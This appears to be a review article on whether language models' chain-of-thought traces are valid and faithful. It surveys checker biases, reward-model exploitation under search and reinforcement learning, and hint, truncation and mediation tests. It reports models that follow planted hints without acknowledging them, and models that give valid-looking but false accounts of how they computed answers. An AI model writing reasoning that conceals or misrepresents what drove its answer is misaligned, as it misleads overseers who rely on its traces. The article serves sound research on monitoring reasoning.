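These models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less biased. The results still suggest that a judge model should reason before giving a verdict, especially when a step reaches a true conclusion by a bad inference. Tests that contain only mathematics problems may miss this bias, because few of their conclusions are things people already believe.

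The 2025 paper *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* reports another bias, in which reward models respond more to consistency of form than to the question the trace is supposed to answer. A checker with this bias could give a high score to a tidy solution of a slightly different problem. To guard against this, Barkallah and colleagues first check whether the theorem in a proof matches the assigned problem.

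### When a model optimises against the checker

A checker's mistakes do more damage when a search or a training process looks for whatever scores highest. Agrawal and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a model writes many solutions, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the system picks one that passed. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct and α the share of incorrect ones that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every correct solution, the chance of picking a correct one approaches

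p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as the number of solutions grows. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%. Writing more solutions can't raise it, because the accepted errors grow in number along with the accepted correct solutions. If the checker instead rejected every incorrect solution and half of the correct ones, the chance would approach 100%. Wrongly rejecting good solutions costs time, but wrongly accepting bad ones limits accuracy. Real PRMs give graded scores, so the exact limit doesn't carry over to them.

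Reinforcement learning can amplify the same mistakes. A common objective rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The best solution multiplies each step's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results. Here r is the step's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a right and a wrong step start out equally likely, but the PRM gives the wrong one 0.9 and the right one 0.7. With β = 0.1, the trained model would write the wrong step e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the right one. This happens even if the model has no information about the PRM, because training reinforces whatever the PRM overrates.

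Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with either the original Qwen PRM or PRISM as the reward. With PRISM, the model's accuracy was higher on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%) and MATH-500 (15.8% against 14.2%), but slightly lower on two other sets. On AIME, a harder competition, it was zero with both PRMs. These scores cover only final answers, so they don't show whether training with the original PRM taught the model to write more of the wrong steps that this PRM accepts.

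## How is it tested whether a model used its trace, and whether the trace is faithful?

To find out whether a model used its trace, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. This measures causal reliance. Faithfulness is harder to test, and many tests described as measuring it actually measure reliance.

### Cutting, damaging and rewording the trace

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, described four tests that researchers still build on. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and collected 100 traces per question, with an average length of four sentences. They then changed the traces in four ways:

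- *Truncation.* They cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. If the model already gives its usual answer after the first sentence, the later ones probably didn't decide it.
- *Inserted mistakes.* Another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there.
- *Filler.* They replaced the whole trace with dots, to see whether extra computation alone explains why traces improve answers.
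- *Paraphrase.* They reworded the start of the trace and let the model write the rest, to see whether the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss.

In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the share of the population with at least four is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20% in the trace, and this changed the model's answer. The model continued to 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67% even though 7.2% was available.

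The first two columns of figures below give roughly the average share of answers that changed.

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

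Reliance varied greatly between tasks and didn't correspond to how much the traces improved accuracy. The model relied on its traces more for LogiQA than for any other task except AQuA, although they barely improved its accuracy on LogiQA. Filler dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the traces barely changed it, so Lanham and colleagues found no sign of hidden computation or a hidden code. The model is old and its traces were very short, so the tests are now more useful than the results.

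If inserting a mistake into the trace doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have used the trace and corrected the mistake in the continuation. Lanham and colleagues also warn against inferring too much about faithfulness from reliance, because a trace can be faithful even if the answer was fixed before the model wrote it, and unfaithful even if the answer wasn't.

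### Two routes from question to answer

A question can influence the answer through the trace, but it can also do so directly, because the model still has the question in its input when it answers. Causal mediation analysis measures the two routes separately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use it to study hints that point to a particular answer. Let x be the question and xₕ the same question with a hint. Let c and cₕ be the traces that the model writes for each. If p(x, c) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading x and c, then

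direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

Researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint to the question while keeping the original trace. They measure the indirect effect by keeping the original question and replacing the trace with the one the model wrote when it had the hint.

Suppose the triangle problem, whose answer is 30, comes with the remark "A professor thinks the answer is 34." These invented numbers are the probabilities that the model answers 34:

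| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Question with the hint | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, so the hint has more influence through the trace than directly. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, which is 0.15 more than the sum of the direct and indirect effects, because the hint and the altered trace reinforce each other.

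Zaman and Srivastava computed these effects for traces that never mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect when metadata in the prompt stated the answer. The indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the correct options in worked examples and the hinted option in the question itself.

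### Scoring one step at a time

These tests mostly treat the trace as a whole. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) test a single step at a time. They corrupt the step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs", and delete everything after it. They then measure how much confidence the model loses compared with when it has the complete original trace.

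They define confidence as a margin, which is the model's raw score for the best correct token minus its score for the best other token. They divide this by a constant S that reflects how widely the model's scores usually vary. Normalized logit difference decay (NLDD) is then

NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|.

NLDD is 75 if the margin falls from 4 to 1, and −50 if it rises from 4 to 6. S cancels out because it divides both margins, so only the division by the clean margin puts different models on one scale.

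| Model | GSM8K (primary-school maths) | PrOntoQA (generated logic problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA problems correctly, yet became more confident when its trace was corrupted. A model that ignored its trace would score about 0, but Gemma's margin changed by half, so the trace affected the model in some way. The score therefore doesn't establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the trace was a rationalisation of an answer Gemma already had.

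Deleting the later steps also makes the scores harder to interpret. A high score may be due to the missing steps rather than the corrupted one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough. They also report a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through a trace, after which steps have little or negative effect. But for Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the last of the 16 steps had the greatest effect, so there were no later steps where the effect could decline.

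### When either of two steps is enough

Corrupting one step also gives a misleading result when another step supplies the same information. Suppose a trace calculates c = 13 by Pythagoras and then adds, "Check: 5, 12, 13 is a well-known triple, so c = 13." If we corrupt either step alone, the model can use the other and still answer 13. A test that corrupts one step at a time would therefore classify both as decorative, even if corrupting them together would change the answer.

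In a forum post about their research, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish "and" steps, which determine the answer only together with other steps, from "or" steps, which are enough by themselves. They designed a measure for both, the true-thinking score, in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025). To score a step s, they slightly alter its numbers to get s′. They do this once with the earlier steps C intact and once with those steps altered as well (C′). If y is the answer that the model gives after its full trace, then

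necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′),

sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′),

score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2.

The absolute values are there because a model can also use a step that leads it away from y. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Earlier steps intact: s → s′ | Earlier steps altered: s → s′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" step | 0.95 → 0.15 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.40 |
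| "Or" step | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 0.355 |
| Decorative step | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0 |

A test of necessity alone would give the "or" step 0.01 and miss it.

Zhao and colleagues ask the model for its answer immediately after the step, so no later step can compensate for the alteration. But a step that only prepares for later work may score low because the model can't yet reach the answer, whether or not the step is altered. This may partly explain why later steps score higher on average.

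Many steps have almost no effect by this measure. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did over 30% of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were passages where the model appeared to check its work. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy, but it lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones.

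They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own traces after this pruning. Its traces for MATH problems shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about 67% of 732, so the reduction is 33%.)

Another experiment suggests that the wording of a step doesn't determine whether the model uses it. Zhao and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. Adding this difference to the activations at a corrupted step could make the model follow an error it had been ignoring, and subtracting it could make the model ignore an error it had been following.

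### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask what has to be true of a whole trace if the answer is to come from it. They call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A, and they set three requirements:

- *Sufficiency:* the trace settles the answer. In symbols, H(A | C), the uncertainty about A that remains once C is known, is low.
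- *Completeness:* the prompt adds almost nothing to what the trace already reveals about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity:* changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace that leads clearly to 30 is sufficient and complete, but it isn't necessary if the model would have answered 30 anyway. If the model adds up the sides it has written down but a professor's suggestion also influences its answer, the trace is necessary but neither complete nor sufficient. If the trace ends with "the answer is 30 or 34" and the model picks one at random, the trace is complete, because the prompt gives no further help in predicting the answer, but it isn't sufficient.

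Under Jia, Benton and Easley's definitions, a perfectly sufficient trace is also complete, so the three properties are not quite logically independent, although the paper calls them that. This follows because I(P; A | C) can never be larger than H(A | C). If a trace leaves no uncertainty about a model's answer, the prompt can't provide any more information about it. In practice, a trace can be measured as sufficient but incomplete, because the paper measures sufficiency with a separate model that reads the trace. That model might confidently answer 30 from the trace, while a hint in the prompt leads the original model to answer 34.

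For the other two requirements, they either block the model's access to the prompt or the trace while it answers, or calculate how much small changes in each would affect the answer. They tried these measures on two models whose answers had changed after a hint. A panel of four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen scored as more faithful on the sensitivity measures, as expected, but as less faithful on the necessity measure that blocks the trace.

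They conclude that this measure is unreliable. But Qwen may both acknowledge hints more often and depend less on its trace, in which case the measure was right about necessity. Two models are also too few to validate a measure, since even a meaningless one has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key hidden in the metadata. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. The method is useful because the researchers know one thing that influenced the answer.

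*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran such a test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Acknowledgment was less common for hints that relied on sycophancy (53.9%) or on consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%). For comparison, Young cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

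Such comparisons are risky because the rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces:

| Method | All hints | "Sycophancy" hints | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for 38 text patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| The same search, then a vote of three language models on the remaining traces | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
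| Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

A trace might contain the sentence "The professor suggests 34, but let me work it out," and then reach 34 by a calculation. The text search would count this as an acknowledgement, while a judge looking for a reason might not. Among the sycophancy hints, search-and-vote accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted 2 that search-and-vote rejected. The models' ranking also depended on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 under search-and-vote and seventh under Claude. The range of 39.7% to 89.9% in *Lie to Me* comes from Claude's judgments.

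### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests treat incompleteness as unfaithfulness. Any short account of a model's computation must omit some of it, so a trace could leave out the hint and still describe other parts of the computation correctly. They support this with three kinds of evidence, all from traces that didn't mention a hint or from models that often failed to mention one.

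First, other tests give different results from the hint test. Replacing such traces with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% for one model. Another method makes a model unlearn a single reasoning step and then checks whether its answer changes without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

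They also sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint, among those that switch to the hinted answer. If n traces switch and c of them mention it, the chance for one question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, this came close to 90% for gemma-3-4b-it at k = 16, though it stayed below 50% for the other two small models. It hardly rose at all for the metadata and black-square hints. Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is therefore incompleteness, since the model can mention the professor if it has enough attempts.

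This argument is weak. If a model mentions the hint in only 10% of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces is 81%, but an overseer usually reads only one. The flat curves don't support the argument either, because a mention rate of 0.1% would rise to only 1.6% over 16 traces. The language model that looked for mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, it found only 31% of the real ones, and checking 16 traces gave it many chances to make a false report. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces without any of the hint's words and got the same results, but that check doesn't cover the repeated sampling.

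The remaining evidence is the indirect effect described earlier. It shows that a trace can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, which is evidence that the model relies on the trace. But the same effect would occur if the hint led the model to invent a faulty calculation ending in 34 and then follow it. That trace would affect the answer while misrepresenting where the 34 came from.

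Even so, Zaman and Srivastava's distinction is correct. A failed hint test shows that the trace left out something that changed the answer, but not that the steps it contains are false. A trace that passes may still describe everything except the hint wrongly. Whether an omission alone makes a trace unfaithful depends on the definition. It does for Barez and colleagues, who require an explanation to identify the factors that mattered.

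### An answer that depends only on the trace

In a 2024 forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticised the whole approach. According to the post, published tests mostly check whether the trace alone determines the answer, with the question affecting the answer only through the trace. That property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trace to describe the model's thinking.

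A trace can be faithful even if the model didn't use it, because it may accurately record work that the model had already finished internally. A trace that the model did use can still be unfaithful, because the answer may depend on it in an unexpected way. For instance, the text might give one reason for an answer while its wording encodes the reason the model actually uses. Lanham and colleagues' paraphrase test can detect some codes of this kind, since rewording should destroy them, but it can't detect an ordinary false reason, which survives rewording.

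The post also questions whether we should want the answer to follow the trace. Imagine someone asks you which language most people in Paris speak, then takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and returns control just in time for you to finish the sentence. If you say "French", you are telling the truth, but a test with inserted mistakes would count you as unfaithful. Larger models may therefore do worse on such tests just because they find more of the questions easy. This objection is strong against inserted mistakes on easy questions. It has less force against truncation, which adds no false statements, and none against hint tests, where the model writes the whole trace itself.

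### The missing ground truth

The tests are harder to judge because nobody has a full description of how a large language model produces an answer, so researchers can't compare the trace with that process. A hint test supplies one known influence, but the rest of the computation remains unknown.

More experiments of the same kind can't fully make up for this. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a faithful mechanism and one whose trace plays no real part respond identically to every intervention in a test, a detector that uses only those responses can't tell them apart. It receives the same data for both, so it must give both the same verdict. A different intervention might distinguish them, but researchers would have to know which one to try.

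Mohammad and colleagues also found that faithfulness detectors often give inconsistent results, and that over 80% of this inconsistency came from random variation between runs. Combining several runs reduces the inconsistency, but it can't resolve the disagreement between Young's methods, which are based on different standards for the same text.

Researchers can also look inside the model, but interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems with more direct practical value. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to produce. Anthropic's researchers now concentrate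 on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools could show some of what a trace omits, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

The need for such tools is also growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, their traces can leave out more of the reasoning they use.

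Cammarata is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the evidence for hopelessly tangled networks was misread. Even if this is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not by itself explain how a model reached a particular answer. Researchers would still have to work out how those neurons interacted over the thousands of tokens in a long trace, then compare the result with what the model wrote.

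## Can a valid trace be unfaithful?

A valid trace can be unfaithful. Suppose again that two models write the same six-step triangle trace. Model A calculates as written, while model B has memorised the 5-12-13 triangle. The trace is valid in both cases but faithful only for A.

Let v(q, S) be any score computed from the question q and the trace S. Both models have the same q and S, so v gives them the same score and must be wrong about the faithfulness of at least one. This holds whether v comes from a logical solver, a process reward model or a judge far more capable than any today, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the two models. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between a model's internal states and its visible text.

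A toy experiment makes the two mechanisms exact. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, small transformers learn to work out a × b − c modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. They write one intermediate step, for example:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

A model could compute the 96 from the intermediate step "18 − 19", or skip that step and work directly from "2 × 9 − 19". If every chain in the training data is correct, both methods produce the same text and fit the data perfectly. Researchers have to alter the intermediate step to tell them apart. If they change the 18 to 20, a model that uses the step answers 1, and a model that skips it still answers 96.

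Models trained on clean data learned to use the step. According to the paper, this is because training favours the simpler rule, which here takes one operation instead of two. Models skipped the step only when enough of the intermediate steps in their training data were wrong. The argument therefore shows that a valid trace can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens.

### What a text score can still do

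Validity may still help identify faithful traces within one population. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 traces are faithful, and 72 of those are valid, while only 5 of the 20 unfaithful ones are valid. Then 94% of the valid traces are faithful (72 of 77), compared with 35% of the invalid ones (8 of 23). If further training teaches the model to write valid steps whether or not it uses them, all 100 traces become valid, and validity no longer helps identify the 80 faithful ones.

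For a single model, a score based only on the text could in principle measure faithfulness perfectly. Whenever the model writes the same text in answer to the same question, it performs the same computation, apart from rounding, so a lookup table could hold the correct verdict for every trace. But someone would have to examine the model to fill in the table.

Clues to unfaithfulness that work on one set of traces often fail on another. Mohammad and colleagues tested six families of faithfulness detectors on traces from eight kinds of model. They scored each detector on how well it ranked faithful traces above unfaithful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every existing detector's score fell by at least 0.15 when the model, subject or language changed. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 across languages.

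A high correlation can also come from how the labels define unfaithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful traces, counts gaps, contradictions and irrelevant steps as one of its two kinds of unfaithfulness, so a validity checker will match many of those labels by definition.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the best-known real example. It traces the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. The first path gave a total near 92 and the second gave a last digit of 5, so the sum had to be 95.

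When asked how it got 95, the model described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Every step of that explanation is valid. Anthropic suggests the mismatch between the explanation and the model's actual computation may come from training. The model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but it has to learn to do sums "in its head" without such a guide.

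This is strong evidence that a model can give a valid but false account of its own work, with two qualifications. First, the model wrote its explanation after the answer, in reply to a further question, so the explanation isn't a reasoning trace in the sense used here. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to reach the answer. Second, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so some carrying may have gone undetected.

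Barez and colleagues classify the case as incompleteness, because the explanation leaves out the lookup-table features that the model used for the sum. That seems too generous, because the explanation describes a carrying procedure for which the researchers found no evidence. An incomplete explanation would have mentioned one of the two paths and left out the other.

### A valid derivation with the hint left out

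In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie looked for traces that are valid but leave out something that affected the answer. They asked six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions on arithmetic, science and general facts, with and without the right answer presented as a user's guess. For each model, they took 30 cases in which adding the guess changed the model's answer from wrong to right. One of the researchers then read all 180 traces.

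For each of the six models, 90% to 100% of the traces didn't acknowledge the guess, and 36% to 59% of those were still logically valid derivations of the answer. Across all six, these percentages work out to 173 traces that left out the guess, of which 87, or about half, were valid. None of the 87 has an invalid step for a step checker to reject.

The guess may not have produced all of these answers. Without the guess in the prompt, OLMo scored 10% on the yes-or-no questions and Mistral 17%, although answering at random would score about 50%. Many of their "wrong" answers were probably missing or in the wrong format, and a longer prompt may have been enough to fix that. The experiment did not test this by replacing the guess with an irrelevant sentence.

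Even when the guess mattered, the trace may describe the calculation accurately and omit only what led the model to it. Richards and colleagues call these traces "correct-but-incomplete", which fits the evidence. The 180 selected cases don't support their stronger conclusion that chains of thought are "structurally post-hoc".

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

A trace can also mislead readers about when the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they used the logit lens to convert the model's internal state into token probabilities. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet.

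In the triangle trace, the 30 first appears in step 6. If the internal signal passes 0.3 at step 3 and stays there, the comparison looks like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed internally | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Answer in the text | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The two rows match on three of the six steps, or 50%. The average across all the models and problem sets was 61.9%, but it depended heavily on the task. Llama-3.1-8B matched on 91.4% of steps in the PrOntoQA logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B matched on only 4.4% in a set of planning problems called ProsQA.

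The most common kind of mismatch, at 58.0% of those detected, was a step during which the internal signal hardly changed. Li and colleagues interpret these steps as text the model writes after its answer is fixed. As evidence, they report that replacing the text of steps with only this kind of mismatch changed accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points.

But they also found that in 85% of these cases, the signal did not lock onto the answer two or more steps before the text stated it. A flat signal could also mean that the text had already given the answer and the logit lens failed to detect it. We therefore can't use the 61.9% to estimate how often a model knows its answer early.

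The study also measures when a model has the answer, not how it got it. A model might have the 30 by step 3 because it recalled the triangle, or because it had already squared, added and taken the root internally. Steps 4 to 6 would misdescribe the computation if the model recalled the triangle, but could describe it accurately if it did the arithmetic.

### Answering yes to both questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints or editing traces. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places. The correct answer is Yes for exactly one question in each pair. Fifteen models and a pretrained baseline model answered each question ten times.

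A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards Yes or No on that type of question. The rate ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions remain ambiguous, so ambiguity alone might explain the lowest rates.

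The models often changed the facts. In an invented example, a model asked whether film A came out later than film B might write, "A came out in 1997 and B in 1996, so yes." Asked whether B came out later than A, it might write, "A came out in 1994 and B in 1996, so yes." Both inferences are valid, so a checker that reads one trace at a time can find the problem only by looking up the dates, which tests truth rather than validity.

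In other pairs, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered No again, arguing that the two places are on different continents and too far apart to compare.

The altered facts may arise because the wording of a question affects which date a model recalls, and the trace may then accurately describe how the model used that date. Arcuschin and colleagues argue against this explanation because the errors follow the lean towards Yes or No, and because a model's activations already contain some information about that lean before it starts to reason. Their best evidence is the pairs in which the facts stay the same, which differences in recall can't explain. In the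 median model, these made up 18% of the unfaithful pairs, while 52% had altered facts and no change of argument.

The cases that best establish unfaithfulness are not the best examples of valid reasoning. For example, "They are on different continents, so neither is south of the other" is an invalid inference. The pairs with altered facts usually contain valid inferences, but differences in recall, rather than unfaithfulness, might explain them. The experiment is therefore good evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but only moderate evidence of reasoning that is both valid and unfaithful.

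### Correct traces and wrong answers

Conversely, the trace can be right when the answer is wrong. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati studied this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), using distillation, where a small model learns from worked examples. They trained two small models on questions about supplied passages. Each training trace named the type of question and the relevant passage, so a program could check both parts.

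One question asks where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. In a correct trace, the relation is "during" and the matching job is the one he held at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The answer should then be the museum.

The table shows how often Llama-3.2-1B answered wrongly after training on correct traces.

| Dataset | Wrong answers after a correct trace | Wrong answers overall |
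|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| MARCO (web search questions) | 94.8% | 66.3% |
| bAbI (simple stories) | 5.5% | 5.6% |

The figures in the middle column fit the paper's other results if they are shares of the correct traces. The paper presents them as shares of all samples, but only 21.4% of the MARCO traces picked out the right passage, so 94.8% of the samples can't have had a correct trace.

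On this reading, a correct trace made almost no difference on bAbI and only a modest one on CoTemp QA. The MARCO figure may reflect strict marking more than bad answers, since neither model got even 2% right there before training. These models are also tiny, and after naming the right passage they still have to extract the answer from it. Still, the results show that a model can write correct steps without reaching the answer they support. An overseer can catch this by checking that the final answer follows from the trace. That check can't catch a model that recalls the perimeter and writes out a flawless calculation, because the answer does follow from the trace.

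### A record of work already done

One reply, from Lanham and colleagues, is that a trace can be truthful even if the model settled on its answer before writing it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers some evidence for treating early answers and unfaithful reasoning as distinct. In its experiments, models mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace when their initial belief was strong, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when it was weak.

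This reply is a sound objection to treating the 61.9% as a rate of faithfulness. It doesn't affect the argument about the two triangle models, because model B never did the calculation. It also applies only to problems that a model can solve without writing anything down.

Under this reply, anyone who claims that a trace accurately records earlier work also has to show that the work appears in the model's activations. Anthropic's researchers did this for a different problem. When Claude wrote out the steps for the square root of 0.64, they found internal features that represented the square root of 64.

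### When the trace is the product

A second reply is that faithfulness often doesn't matter. If a mathematician asks for a proof, a valid one is enough to show that the theorem follows from the axioms. As with machine-checked proofs, it makes no difference how the model found the argument. Nwadike and colleagues make a related case for evaluating reasoning traces in general, arguing that researchers should measure and improve faithfulness rather than stop evaluating traces because it is imperfect.

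The reply is correct for proofs, but only because a new fact can't undermine a valid proof unless it shows that a premise is false. Most other reasoning can be undermined even when all its premises are true. A medical trace might list three symptoms that support a diagnosis and leave out a test result that counts against it. Each sentence may be true and each inference reasonable, yet the conclusion is unsafe. A doctor who reads the trace needs to know what evidence the model was given and didn't use, even if the doctor has no interest in the model itself.

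Validity is also not enough to predict what the model will do next. Richards and colleagues compare this with school exams, where a teacher can judge a student's general ability from a few worked problems, as long as the student actually carried out the steps. The triangle trace is good evidence that model A can also find the hypotenuse for legs of 7 cm and 11 cm (√170, or about 13.04 cm). Model B memorised the original triangle, so its trace is evidence only about that one.

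Richards and colleagues suggest relying more on traces made up of actions, such as searches and calculator calls, because the system has carried out the recorded steps. Such a log can show that a calculator returned 13, but not that the model used the 13, since a model that had already memorized the answer could make the same call and answer without using the result.

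## Can a faithful trace be invalid?

Suppose a model calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle by adding the legs. For a triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, it writes "c = 5 + 12 = 17, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 17 = 34." The first step is invalid, since c² should be 169. The trace is still faithful, because it accurately records the bad reasoning that produced the answer.

A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the trace is faithful. If the question came with the remark "A professor thinks the answer is 34," a model might have started from the 34, made up a hypotenuse to fit, and written the same trace. The trace would then be unfaithful as well as invalid.

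### Does faithful reasoning have to be sound?

Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful trace. Its steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the trace must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The honest trace about the 17 can meet the first three requirements but not the fourth.

Barez and colleagues call soundness necessary but also say that it isn't strictly required. A charitable reading is that they mean it is necessary for a different purpose, since they explain that people sometimes want a model's own reasoning to be sound so that its decision process gives them useful signals. That is a reasonable thing to want, but a trace can describe a model accurately even when the model's reasoning is unsound.

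They could drop the soundness requirement with little effect. Their one-sentence summary of faithfulness omits it, and their table of the ways traces fail lists it only under silent error correction. That failure also violates two of their other requirements, so it would still count as unfaithful.

Nwadike and colleagues write that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect, and they treat validity as the more direct evidence of reasoning ability. Separating validity from faithfulness helps diagnose a model's errors. A model whose trace accurately shows it adding the legs needs to learn the Pythagorean theorem, while a model that works backwards from the professor's 34 has a different problem. A definition of faithfulness that includes soundness would give both traces the same label.

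Someone who wants to act on a trace, such as a doctor who needs reasoning that is both faithful and valid, could ask for both properties by name instead of combining them into a single standard. The combined standard would also be risky as a training target, because a model could satisfy it by writing correct geometry while getting its answers some other way.

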